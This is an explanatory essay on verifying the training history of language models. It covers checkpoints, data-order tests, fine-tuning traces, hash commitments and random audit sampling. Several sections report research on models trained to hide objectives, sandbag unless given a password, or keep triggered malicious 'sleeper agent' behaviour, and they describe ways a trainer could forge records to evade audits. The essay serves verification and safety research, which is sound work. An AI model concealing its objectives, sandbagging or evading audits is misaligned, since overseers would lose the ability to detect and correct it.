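# Verifying intermediate training states of AI models that cannot be inspected afterwards

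## How a training state is lost

A large language model is a program built around billions of numbers, called weights. Developers find useful values for the weights through training, in which a computer starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, many thousands of times, using examples. Each adjustment overwrites the previous values. The released model is the last in a long series of versions, most of which are usually gone by the time anyone has a question about them.

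An engineer may suspect that a faulty chip corrupted the numbers halfway through training. A government may want to know whether a company trained on forbidden data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking rules on large training runs. One of its example rules forbids a model that has had a certain kind of training from exceeding a set benchmark score, and compliance with that rule depends on what the model was like partway through training. The trainer runs the training and makes a claim about it, and the verifier checks the claim.

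### One training step

At each step, the computer runs the model on a batch, a small portion of the training examples. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is usually to predict the next token. A formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally, a rule called the optimizer adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss.

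The simplest optimizer subtracts from each weight *w* its gradient *g* times a small constant, the learning rate *η*. Large language models mostly use a more elaborate rule, Adam or a close variant, which stores two running averages for every weight: *m* for recent gradients and *v* for their squares. With the default constants in AMD's *TorchTitan backend configuration reference*, a settings guide for a widely used training program, *m* becomes 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*, *v* becomes 0.95*v* + 0.05*g*², and *w* becomes roughly *w* − *ηm*/√*v*. (This leaves out a correction for the first few steps and some small terms.)

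*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, defines a training step as a function T that takes the current model and a batch and returns a new model. Training is then a chain of models, f₀ → f₁ → … → fₖ. In practice, this chain can't be reversed, because recovering fₖ₋₁ from fₖ means undoing an update that depends on a gradient computed at the lost weights of fₖ₋₁.

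### The stages of a run

Developers repeat this step under changing conditions. In pre-training, the model predicts enormous amounts of general text. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at tasks (rollouts), a program or another model (the grader) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning is harder to check later because the model generates much of the training data along the way, so the trainer has no complete list of it beforehand.

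*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for a real training run. The 32-billion-weight model was first pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which works out at between 650,000 and 700,000 steps. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data and one on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about nine more days.

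Even in this account, training branched. The team ran the mathematics-and-code stage twice in parallel and merged the results, so no single training step produced the merged model. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates side by side.

Commercial runs look even messier. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one job on 1,000 GPUs that breakdowns and changes to the training method split into 28 separate runs in ten days. Across the company's platform, the paper reports 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, or 17.3% of all recorded incidents. Even an honest trainer who says "we trained this model with this code on this data" is therefore often simplifying.

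### What a training state contains

A training state is everything needed to continue a run from a given step, and the weights are only part of it. *SOLAR* (2026), a system that adjusts the learning rate during pre-training and can return to an earlier point after a failure, restores the weights, the optimizer values, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the settings for mixed-precision arithmetic, the state of the random-number generator on each processor and the position in the data. After a deliberately damaging jump in the learning rate, restoring these returned the run to its original path to within 3×10⁻⁷, with identical training samples. *SOLAR* does not restore the state of the small learned controller that sets the learning rate. The controller keeps the effects of the failure, so a complete record of such a run would need to include its state as well.

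The weights alone are not enough to resume a training run on its original path. Suppose a weight's gradients under Adam have alternated between +1 and −1. Their running average *m* settles at about 0.05 in size, while *v*, the running average of their squares, stays at 1, so each update moves the weight by about a twentieth of the learning rate. If the run restarts from the weights with an empty optimizer, Adam's correction for early steps makes the first update a full learning rate, nearly twenty times as large. Similar changes across billions of weights take the resumed run off its old path immediately. Losing the random-number state or the data position also changes the run, because it will then draw different examples. *CropCop* (2026), an account of training a plant-disease classifier on a service that kept cutting sessions off, warns that without these items an interrupted run can silently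 become "a different experiment".

The missing part, the optimizer data, is also the largest. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer data for a model with 7 billion weights. The optimizer data is about six times as large because the working weights take two bytes each, while the optimizer keeps *m*, *v* and a more precise copy of each weight at four bytes apiece. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), the guide for the PyTorch programming library, gives a lower figure for a full save, two to three times the size of the model alone, which fits training that stores everything at one precision.

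A checkpoint is a copy of either the training state or the weights alone, saved at one step. A verifier who receives "the checkpoints" should find out which kind they are. AMD's default settings store only the weights in the final checkpoint.

Suppose a training run lasts 100,000 steps and the trainer saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, which Wan and colleagues describe as usual practice. Counting the starting point, the run passes through 100,001 states, of which the trainer saves 1,001. These checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments of 100 steps each. At the checkpoint sizes that Maurya and colleagues measured, keeping all of them would take about 95 terabytes.

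### Four ways to lose a state

A training state becomes impossible to inspect when the next update overwrites it before it is saved, when someone deletes the saved copy, when nobody can recompute it, or when later training changes the behaviour that would have exposed a fault.

A training state is normally lost when the next update overwrites it. In the example run, this happens to 99,000 states, which exist only in the chips' memory. Saving more often is technically possible. Wan and colleagues report saving a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% extra time. But they built their system to recover quickly from breakdowns, and checkpoints for that purpose don't have to be kept for long.

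A file labeled with a step number does not always hold the state at that step. Inkawhich warns of a common mistake in which a developer stores the "best" model by reference instead of copying it, so later training steps keep changing the saved version. *LayerCheck* (2026) deliberately saves fast-changing layers of the network more often than slow ones. After a failure, it assembles the latest copy of each layer into a checkpoint that may match no state the run was ever in. This is a sensible way to save storage, but such a checkpoint is poor evidence of the state at a particular step. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also copies the state out in pieces over several steps, but it sends the gradients too and uses them to bring all the pieces up to the same step.

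Training software may then delete the checkpoints it saved, even if no one intends to hide anything. AMD's training program leaves checkpointing off by default. Once a user turns it on, the program saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and keeps the newest ten. Fast-LLM, another training program, keeps five and deletes the oldest first, according to ServiceNow's *TrainingCheckpointConfig*, although a user can exempt every *n*th save. *SOLAR* keeps two. If the example run kept only its newest ten checkpoints, they would start at step 99,100, and none would remain from the first 99% of training.

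Choosing which checkpoints to keep by score may be worse for a verifier than choosing by age. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.checkpoint*, part of a reinforcement learning toolkit, includes an option to keep only the checkpoints that do best on a chosen measure. This option tends to delete the evidence of a fault first if the fault lowers the score. If the fault raises the score, as when a model has found a way to cheat the grader, the checkpoints that remain are the faulty ones.

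Training data can also be lost. *BatchWeave* (2026), a system for feeding batches to large runs, physically deletes old batches once no surviving checkpoint refers to them. In a test of 1,010 steps, this cut peak storage from 34.85 to 9.76 GiB.

If training repeated exactly, a verifier with enough computing power could recompute any deleted state from f₀. Berghoff's scheme for complete verification assumes this, treating the result as fixed by the starting weights, the data order, the method and the random seeds. Shavit, however, notes that even two repetitions of the same updates would gradually drift apart because of small numerical differences in the hardware, and for large runs he seems right. Engineers can reduce this drift to some extent. At ByteDance, they sometimes repeat a short stretch of training after a restart and check that the loss values match to the last bit, but they do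 this soon after the original computation, while they still have the same machines.

Some training states could not be recovered by re-running the training, even with perfect arithmetic. Wan and colleagues describe GPUs that silently returned wrong results for certain types of number. The errors were irregular, so engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. A wrong gradient from one machine enters the update that all the machines share, so a correct re-run would produce the state the run should have had instead of the corrupted one it did have. In reinforcement learning, the environment may also have changed since the original run, for example if the model practised on a live website.

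Later training can also hide a fault without destroying any files. Suppose that at step 60,000 the model in the example run gives detailed help with a crime, and that fine-tuning then teaches it to refuse. Someone who tests only the finished model will see it refuse, but can't easily tell whether it never gave such help or whether training covered the behaviour up. Berghoff is similarly pessimistic about detecting the effects of poisoned data, which are examples that an attacker plants to manipulate the model, because there are so many possible inputs that later tests are very unlikely to include the ones that trigger the planted behaviour. A surviving checkpoint from step 60,000 would largely solve the problem in this example. So would a hold point, a set moment at which training must stop until it passes an inspection, provided that the inspector thought to ask the model about crime.

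### Two kinds of claim

"The training was sound" can be a claim about the training process or about the model's state at one point. A process claim is that the trainer used the declared data, code and settings. A state claim might be that the model's weights were uncorrupted at that point, or that it lacked a certain behaviour. Evidence for one kind of claim may not support the other.

A trainer could declare a data set, publish a commitment to it (a short value that would expose any later change), and train on exactly that data without anyone noticing that it contains a few hundred planted documents, which cause the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The trainer's claim about the training process would be true, but it would not show that the model is free of such hidden behaviour. Berghoff explicitly acknowledges this limit of his method. It can show which data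 went into the model, but someone still has to check whether the data were harmful.

The reverse case, in which the model is sound but the account of its training is wrong, is probably more common. For example, the loss jumps at step 40,000, and an engineer skips a few bad batches without recording it. Skipping batches is a standard remedy at ByteDance and elsewhere. The model at step 41,000 may pass every test, but the process claim fails because the declared data order is wrong. Silent hardware errors fall between the two cases, since the trainer used the declared data, code and settings but the hardware produced the wrong numbers. A verifier can therefore find a mismatch even when the trainer did not lie.

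### Who is checking

The developer's own staff have the most access, since they can see the weights, data, code, logs and machines. But they can't inspect a deleted or overwritten state any more than anyone else can. The problem they face is usually error, though a dishonest insider is also possible. When a release is fully open, the public has close to the same access as the staff. Ettinger and colleagues published all their intermediate checkpoints along with the data and code, whereas most developers who release weights release only the final ones.

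An outside auditor sees what a contract or law provides, which might be the finished model and some documents, or might also include selected checkpoints and logs. In either case, the developer may have left something out. An auditor acting for a domestic regulator is in a stronger position because, as Shavit points out, governments can require companies to keep records and can punish violations.

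A verifier from another state has the least access and the most reason for suspicion. Shavit assumes that the trainer will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and that it may have help from government hackers. The trainer also won't give a rival its weights or data. In Shavit's design, the foreign verifier therefore starts with hashes, which are short fingerprints of the records that reveal nothing of their contents, and with randomly chosen chips to inspect physically. Programs then check the full records on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier learns only whether the checks passed.

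## What the finished model still reveals about its earlier stages

An outside auditor may receive only the finished model. Its weights result from every earlier training step, so they should hold some evidence about those steps, and researchers have found ways to read part of it. Most of this evidence concerns which data the trainer used and in what order. The weights provide much weaker evidence of how the model behaved at some earlier point.

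### The order of the data

A language model tends to remember text better if it was trained on it late, because later updates gradually weaken the memory of earlier examples. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this tendency to design a statistical test for catching people who pass off someone else's model as their own. A verifier could also use the test to check a declared training history.

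The tester needs a list of training examples in their claimed order and takes a random sample from it. For each sampled passage, the tester computes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester subtracts the log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model. The tester then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the passages' positions in the training order.

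If the trainer shuffled the data and the model has no connection to the run, this correlation should differ from zero only by chance, whatever the data contain. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large. The real correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1. But with a million passages, chance correlations are typically around 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard errors from zero.

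Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of them. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so erasing the evidence seems to make a model worse. The evidence also survived long further training. In one OLMo model, the test still detected the order of the first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. In another, it did so after 2.3 trillion more tokens, although the evidence was weaker (below 10⁻⁴) and the test needed four times as much text.

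Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how models change during training. According to its documentation, it was trained on a large text collection with the duplicates removed. The test strongly suggests that it was actually trained on the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The error was presumably an honest mix-up, but this incidental finding is the most useful result for a verifier because it shows that finished weights can reveal a false claim about how a model was trained, without anyone re-running the training.

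A dishonest trainer could defeat the test by scoring a large set of documents with the finished model, sorting them so that the best-remembered ones come last, and presenting the result as the training order. This false order would get a very low p-value. To rule this out, the trainer would have to publish a commitment to the order before training began.

The test is also insensitive to small exceptions. If an engineer skipped a few bad batches at step 40,000, as in the earlier example, the overall trend would hardly change. A few hundred undeclared documents wouldn't affect the result at all, because the tester samples only from the declared list. The trainer doesn't have to reveal everything, though. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the relative order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. They also obtained low p-values from models that returned only text, without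 probabilities. Verifiers can apply related memory tests to saved checkpoints when they re-run parts of the training.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave clearer traces than pre-training if all the data are about one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some were trained on false facts about subjects such as cake baking, some on bad medical or financial advice, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

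To compare the model before and after fine-tuning, the researchers fed both versions the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text, halfway through the network at the first few tokens, and averaged the differences between the two versions. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages had nothing to do with cakes or cats. When the researchers translated it into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. When they added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote, its output became more like the fine-tuning data. For example, when they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something about cat coffee.

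To measure how much this helps, they gave the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which could also ask both versions of the model up to five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. A similar agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got specific details largely right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

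This kind of comparison needs a saved earlier state, but it doesn't have to be the one immediately before fine-tuning. In a smaller test on models with false facts, Minder and colleagues gave the agent a comparison with the original pre-trained model, from before the general chat training, and the agent did about as well. If the trainer saved successive checkpoints, an inspector could compare those in the same way.

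A trainer can also weaken the traces fairly easily. Minder and colleagues think the traces appear because every fine-tuning example shares a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme all the time. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data reduced the traces substantially. With equal parts, the agents' average score no longer exceeded the level for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This method may therefore miss many of the changes that a verifier cares about.

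Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use a simpler comparison that needs no access to the model's internals. They compare the scores that the model gives every possible next token with and without fine-tuning, before these scores are turned into probabilities. At each position in some ordinary text, they list the 100 or so tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then count which tokens appear on these lists most often. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data they tried, including two to one.

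### Searching for a hidden objective

These experiments mostly involved models that made no effort to hide anything. A harder test is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models (AI graders used in reinforcement learning) prefer, and to exploit these supposed preferences. One claim was that graders give recipes higher marks for including chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide what it was doing. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

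The game fairly closely resembles the problem of a lost training state, because a later stage of training conceals what an earlier stage put in. It also shows why reading the model's answers is not enough. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that the graders' preferences were fictional, so an outsider couldn't recognise them from the answers alone.

Kocher and colleagues later studied this problem in an open copy of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. They found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, among them "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. However, they already had a list of the claims to match the tokens against, and an auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have to work out what it meant. The results also depended on the text they used. A claim about colour words in Spanish answers left visible traces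 only with Spanish or multilingual text. Asking the model directly is a poor alternative. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to the copy and to the original Llama model, and neither gave reliable answers about itself.

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models that an AI agent can investigate repeatedly. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four versions of each behaviour because the researchers planted it in two ways, with documents describing it or example conversations showing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger form of training against confession. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeds if any of its ten final guesses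 is right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well overall but sometimes helped a great deal. On one set of models, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16.

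How the behaviour was trained into the model mattered more than the choice of tool. When it came from documents and the training against confession was weak, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. When it came from example conversations and the training against confession was strong, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The reliability of an audit therefore depends on the training history that the verifier is using it to uncover. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely, so real faults might be harder to find.

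All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their activations, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right.

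Auditors do better when a model's faults aren't concealed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is reassuring about careless or obvious sabotage, but a trainer who expects an inspection has good reason to train the model to conceal its faults.

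### Different data, same weights

Better tools would not remove every difficulty, since two different training histories can end in exactly the same weights. A company asked to remove someone's data from a model, for example, might present a model as proof that it had retrained without the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that, for this reason, the weights can't prove it.

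A training step depends on its batch only through the average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient at the current weights lead to the same next weights. A trainer who wants to hide some documents can therefore replace every batch that contained them in the training record with a permitted batch that gives the same gradient, and the false record will still lead to the real model.

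Two different training examples can change a model's weights in the same way. Consider a model with a single weight *w* that predicts *wx* for an input *x*, where the loss is half the squared difference from the correct answer *y*. The gradient is then *x*(*wx* − *y*). At *w* = 1, the example *x* = 1, *y* = 0 has a gradient of 1, and so does the example *x* = 2, *y* = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, either one moves the weight to 0.9, so you can't tell from the new weight which example the trainer used. At the new weight, the two gradients are 0.9 and 0.6, so a forger who had hidden one example by reporting the other would need a different replacement if the hidden example came up again.

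In a model with billions of weights, it is hard to find a substitute batch whose gradient exactly matches the original's, so forgers use approximate matches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines a successful forgery as a batch without the forbidden data whose gradient differs from the original by less than a small amount ε. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that one such swap can leave the final model almost unchanged even if the substitute batch looks nothing like the original. The proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, but the loss of a large neural network is not bowl-shaped.

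Forgery also looks harder in practice than in theory. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) used existing methods to forge batches at checkpoints throughout training, including on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It compared the forgery errors with the small differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a computation. The errors were closest to those differences when the arithmetic was low-precision and there were only single examples to replace. Even then, they ranged from about the same size to roughly ten times larger. A verifier who recomputes the steps could therefore catch many of these forgeries.

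That defence requires checkpoints. A verifier who has only the final weights can't recompute an intermediate training step, so a forger can write a plausible list of training documents without having to match any gradients. The test of training order wouldn't help much either, since removing a few hundred documents from a list of billions leaves the rest of the order intact. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a trainer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and that someone must be able to check that procedure from outside. This seems right for claims that particular data were absent.

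### Backdoors and sleeper agents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in any model by adding a check for digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who sends questions to the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which would take unrealistically long if the signature scheme is secure. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

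The second construction fools even a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a narrower group of models that learn from random features, where the trainer draws part of the model at random and fits the rest to the data. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. It therefore matters to a verifier who chose the random numbers, as well as which data the trainer used. This doesn't prove that such backdoors exist in large language models, which learn differently, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

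In the best-known experiment on language models, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to act maliciously. They called these models "sleeper agents". They then put them through the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which the trainer provokes bad behaviour to correct it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

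Later work is more encouraging in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues list probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, among the methods that can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In the UK game, probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but the harmless models' odd habits also set them off. Taylor and colleagues had more success removing the hidden behaviour than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but training on other tests did not. Perhaps safety training failed on the sleeper agents because it, too, didn't cover the situations in which they misbehaved. But the password-locked models may have been unusually easy to correct. The same training also sometimes improved the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been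 sandbagging.

### What a missing trace is worth

Traces in a finished model can show that something happened during training, but an auditor who finds none can rarely rule it out. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit finds 86.6% of faults, as the best tool did on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 1.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. The auditor usually doesn't know which detection rate is closer to the truth, and a trainer who is hiding a fault will try to make it harder to find.

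Missing evidence counts against a trainer's account when the training it describes would almost certainly have left some. If a trainer committed to a shuffled data order in advance, and a large sample from it shows no correlation with a finished model of normal quality, the account is probably wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found a near-zero correlation when they tested a Pythia model against the training order of a different one.

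Earlier behaviour may not leave a comparable trace. If later training removed a harmful tendency rather than hiding it, the finished weights may contain no evidence of it.

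## What to save during the run, and how to fix it in place

If a trainer may later have to prove something about step 60,000, it must save enough for someone else to inspect or repeat that part of the run, and it must do so before step 60,001 overwrites the evidence. It must also give the verifier a commitment to the saved record at that time, so that it can't change the record later without being detected.

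### What the record contains

Berghoff's training record includes the network's architecture and starting weights, the loss function, the optimizer, the settings, the random seeds and the examples used in each step. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a system for checking the pre-training of very large models. Their system, not yet fully built, would also record which GPU routines ran and the order in which these added numbers together.

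The company Gensyn recorded most of this when it trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. It trained the model for 80,957 steps and published a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with the data and code, so that outsiders could re-run any step (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*).

A verifier needs full checkpoints to re-run a segment from the middle of training, as the Adam example showed, but needs only the saved weights to query the model as it was at a given step. Donaghy and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits while saving both of Adam's running averages in 32 bits, because a re-run has to start from exactly the same values. Rounding the averages would save space but make an honest run harder to confirm.

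Any re-run requires the data order, as does the memory test on finished models. Berghoff would number the training examples, hash each one and list the numbers that each step used. The trainer then has to disclose only the examples in the segments that the verifier checks. Donaghy and colleagues don't need such a list, because a single seed determines their order. One random generator chooses which source (web pages, code or mathematics, for example) supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. To resume the sequence anywhere, the team saves the number of documents and passes completed for each source, the state of the generator that chooses sources, and any leftover text. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes, so a record made with one would also need to include the cluster's layout.

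The record should also include the number of steps between checkpoints, though a trainer can lie about it. Berghoff warns that a trainer could declare an ordinary number and run many more, using a large amount of poisoned data. Confirming the true number would require re-running that segment.

Without the exact code, a verifier can't confirm what the training rewarded. A trainer could use precisely the declared data but add a term to the loss that pushes the model towards some hidden behaviour. An innocent software update can also change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. A verifier who doesn't know which version ran can't easily tell that difference from tampering.

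The trainer has to save the settings for the whole run, since they rarely stay the same. In OPEN-1B, the batch size grew from 3.1 million tokens to 4.7 million and finally 9.4 million, while the learning rate rose for 667 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak. A verifier who re-ran a late segment with the initial settings would get the wrong weights and might accuse an honest trainer.

Random seeds determine the starting weights as well as the shuffling. Without them, a verifier can't check that the run began from random weights rather than from a model with undeclared prior training. Berghoff's checkpoints also include the state of the random-number generator whenever the verifier can't work it out from the seed and the step number.

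Restarts are easy to leave out of the record. Suppose a run crashes at step 40,070 and resumes from the checkpoint at step 40,000. Steps 40,001 to 40,070 now exist in two versions, and only the later one leads to the final model. If the record doesn't show which one that is, a verifier who re-runs those steps may compare the results with the wrong version. OPEN-1B ran in seven stretches because of engineering problems. After each restart, the team compared hashes of the repeated steps with those from the previous stretch.

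Manual interventions cause a similar problem, because a re-run can't reproduce an engineer's unrecorded decision to skip some batches. By contrast, the OPEN-1B program follows a fixed rule of skipping five updates whenever the gradient becomes too large. This happened twice, and a re-run should skip the same ten updates.

Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model with 175 billion weights, is a good example of an ordinary log. Over about two months, the engineers wrote down crashes, restarts and changes of plan. Meta counted at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. At one point they also switched optimizers, then switched back. A verifier who read this would know to expect sudden changes in the settings, and roughly when. But engineers can't write down errors they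 don't notice, such as silent hardware faults. Written notes also don't specify the exact weights and batches at a restart, and someone could edit the notes later.

### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A trainer that publishes the hash of a checkpoint therefore can't present an altered version later without the verifier noticing.

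Suppose a run has four checkpoints, C₁ to C₄, with hashes h₁ to h₄. The trainer could simply publish all four. In a hash chain, it combines each new hash with the previous result:

a₁ = H(h₁), a₂ = H(a₁, h₂), a₃ = H(a₂, h₃), a₄ = H(a₃, h₄)

Here H means joining the values and hashing the result. The last value, a₄, fixes all four checkpoints and their order. If the trainer later alters C₂, then h₂ changes, and so do a₂, a₃ and a₄. A chain suits a run in progress because the trainer can publish each value as soon as the checkpoint exists, without knowing how many more there will be.

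A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs:

p = H(h₁, h₂), q = H(h₃, h₄), r = H(p, q)

The trainer publishes only r, the root. To prove later that C₃ is part of the record without revealing the other three checkpoints, it gives the verifier C₃, h₄ and p. The verifier hashes C₃ to get h₃, combines this with h₄ to get q, combines p with q, and checks that the result is r.

The verifier would need h₂, h₃ and h₄ to check C₁ against the end of the chain, but only h₂ and q with the tree. The difference grows with the size of the record. For the 1,001 checkpoints in the earlier example, a proof takes at most 10 extra hashes in a tree and up to 1,000 in a chain. Since 1,000 hashes take up only 32 kilobytes, either method would do for the checkpoints. The tree is much more useful for training data, where about 30 hashes can prove that one document belongs to a set of a billion.

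In Berghoff's design, the entry for each checkpoint covers its step number, its weights and the list of data for the following segment. This stops the trainer from later pairing genuine weights with a false list. The trainer also digitally signs the root, so it can't deny making the commitment.

Hashing probably doesn't take enough time to matter. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the batches, weights, gradients and optimizer values at every step, which took about six seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on their full cluster. They used CPUs for this and expect that moving the hashing to the GPUs would remove nearly all the delay. Hashing only every hundredth step would have reduced the delay to about 0.3%, even on CPUs.

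### What a hash leaves open

If a checkpoint matches the hash the trainer published, the verifier knows it is the file the trainer committed to. It may still be fake, because a trainer can hash an invented checkpoint as easily as a real one. To check whether the declared training produced it, someone has to re-run a segment of that training or find other evidence.

If the trainer has deleted the checkpoint, only its 32-byte hash remains. A verifier can't test the model using the hash alone, so it can't find out whether the model gave detailed help with a crime at step 60,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that even a complete chain doesn't show that the trainer still has the files. In their scheme, a trainer that can't produce a sampled item fails the check, and the verifier does not draw a replacement. Otherwise, a trainer could pass by deleting the incriminating files.

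A verifier can recover a deleted state if the trainer kept an earlier full checkpoint and the computation repeats exactly. The verifier re-runs the missing steps and checks the result against the hash saved from the original state. OPEN-1B works this way for the 99 states between consecutive checkpoints. The result must match exactly, because even nearly identical files have entirely different hashes, and most training systems can't guarantee an exact match on different machines.

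### Committing before the draw

Re-running everything usually takes too much compute, so the verifier checks a random sample. The trainer must commit to the whole record before it learns which parts are in the sample.

Suppose the verifier will check 10 of the 1,000 segments in the example run. A trainer that knows which 10 can train honestly in those and cheat in the other 990. A trainer that learns the choice after training but before committing can compute those 10 segments properly and invent the rest of the history. In either case the verifier finds nothing wrong, and checking more segments doesn't help if the trainer always knows which ones. If the trainer can't predict the choice, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run is false and how many segments the verifier checks.

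One solution is to choose the steps to check using public randomness that doesn't exist until after the trainer's commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. In another, proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier picks a secret random number before training and publishes a commitment to it. The trainer extends its hash chain throughout the run. The verifier signs the final value and then reveals the number, which determines the steps to check. This also prevents a verifier, such as a rival state, from waiting to see how the run went and then asking for the segments that would reveal the most about the trainer's methods.

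If the draw comes after the run, however, the trainer has to be able to produce any part of the run until then.

### How much storage this takes

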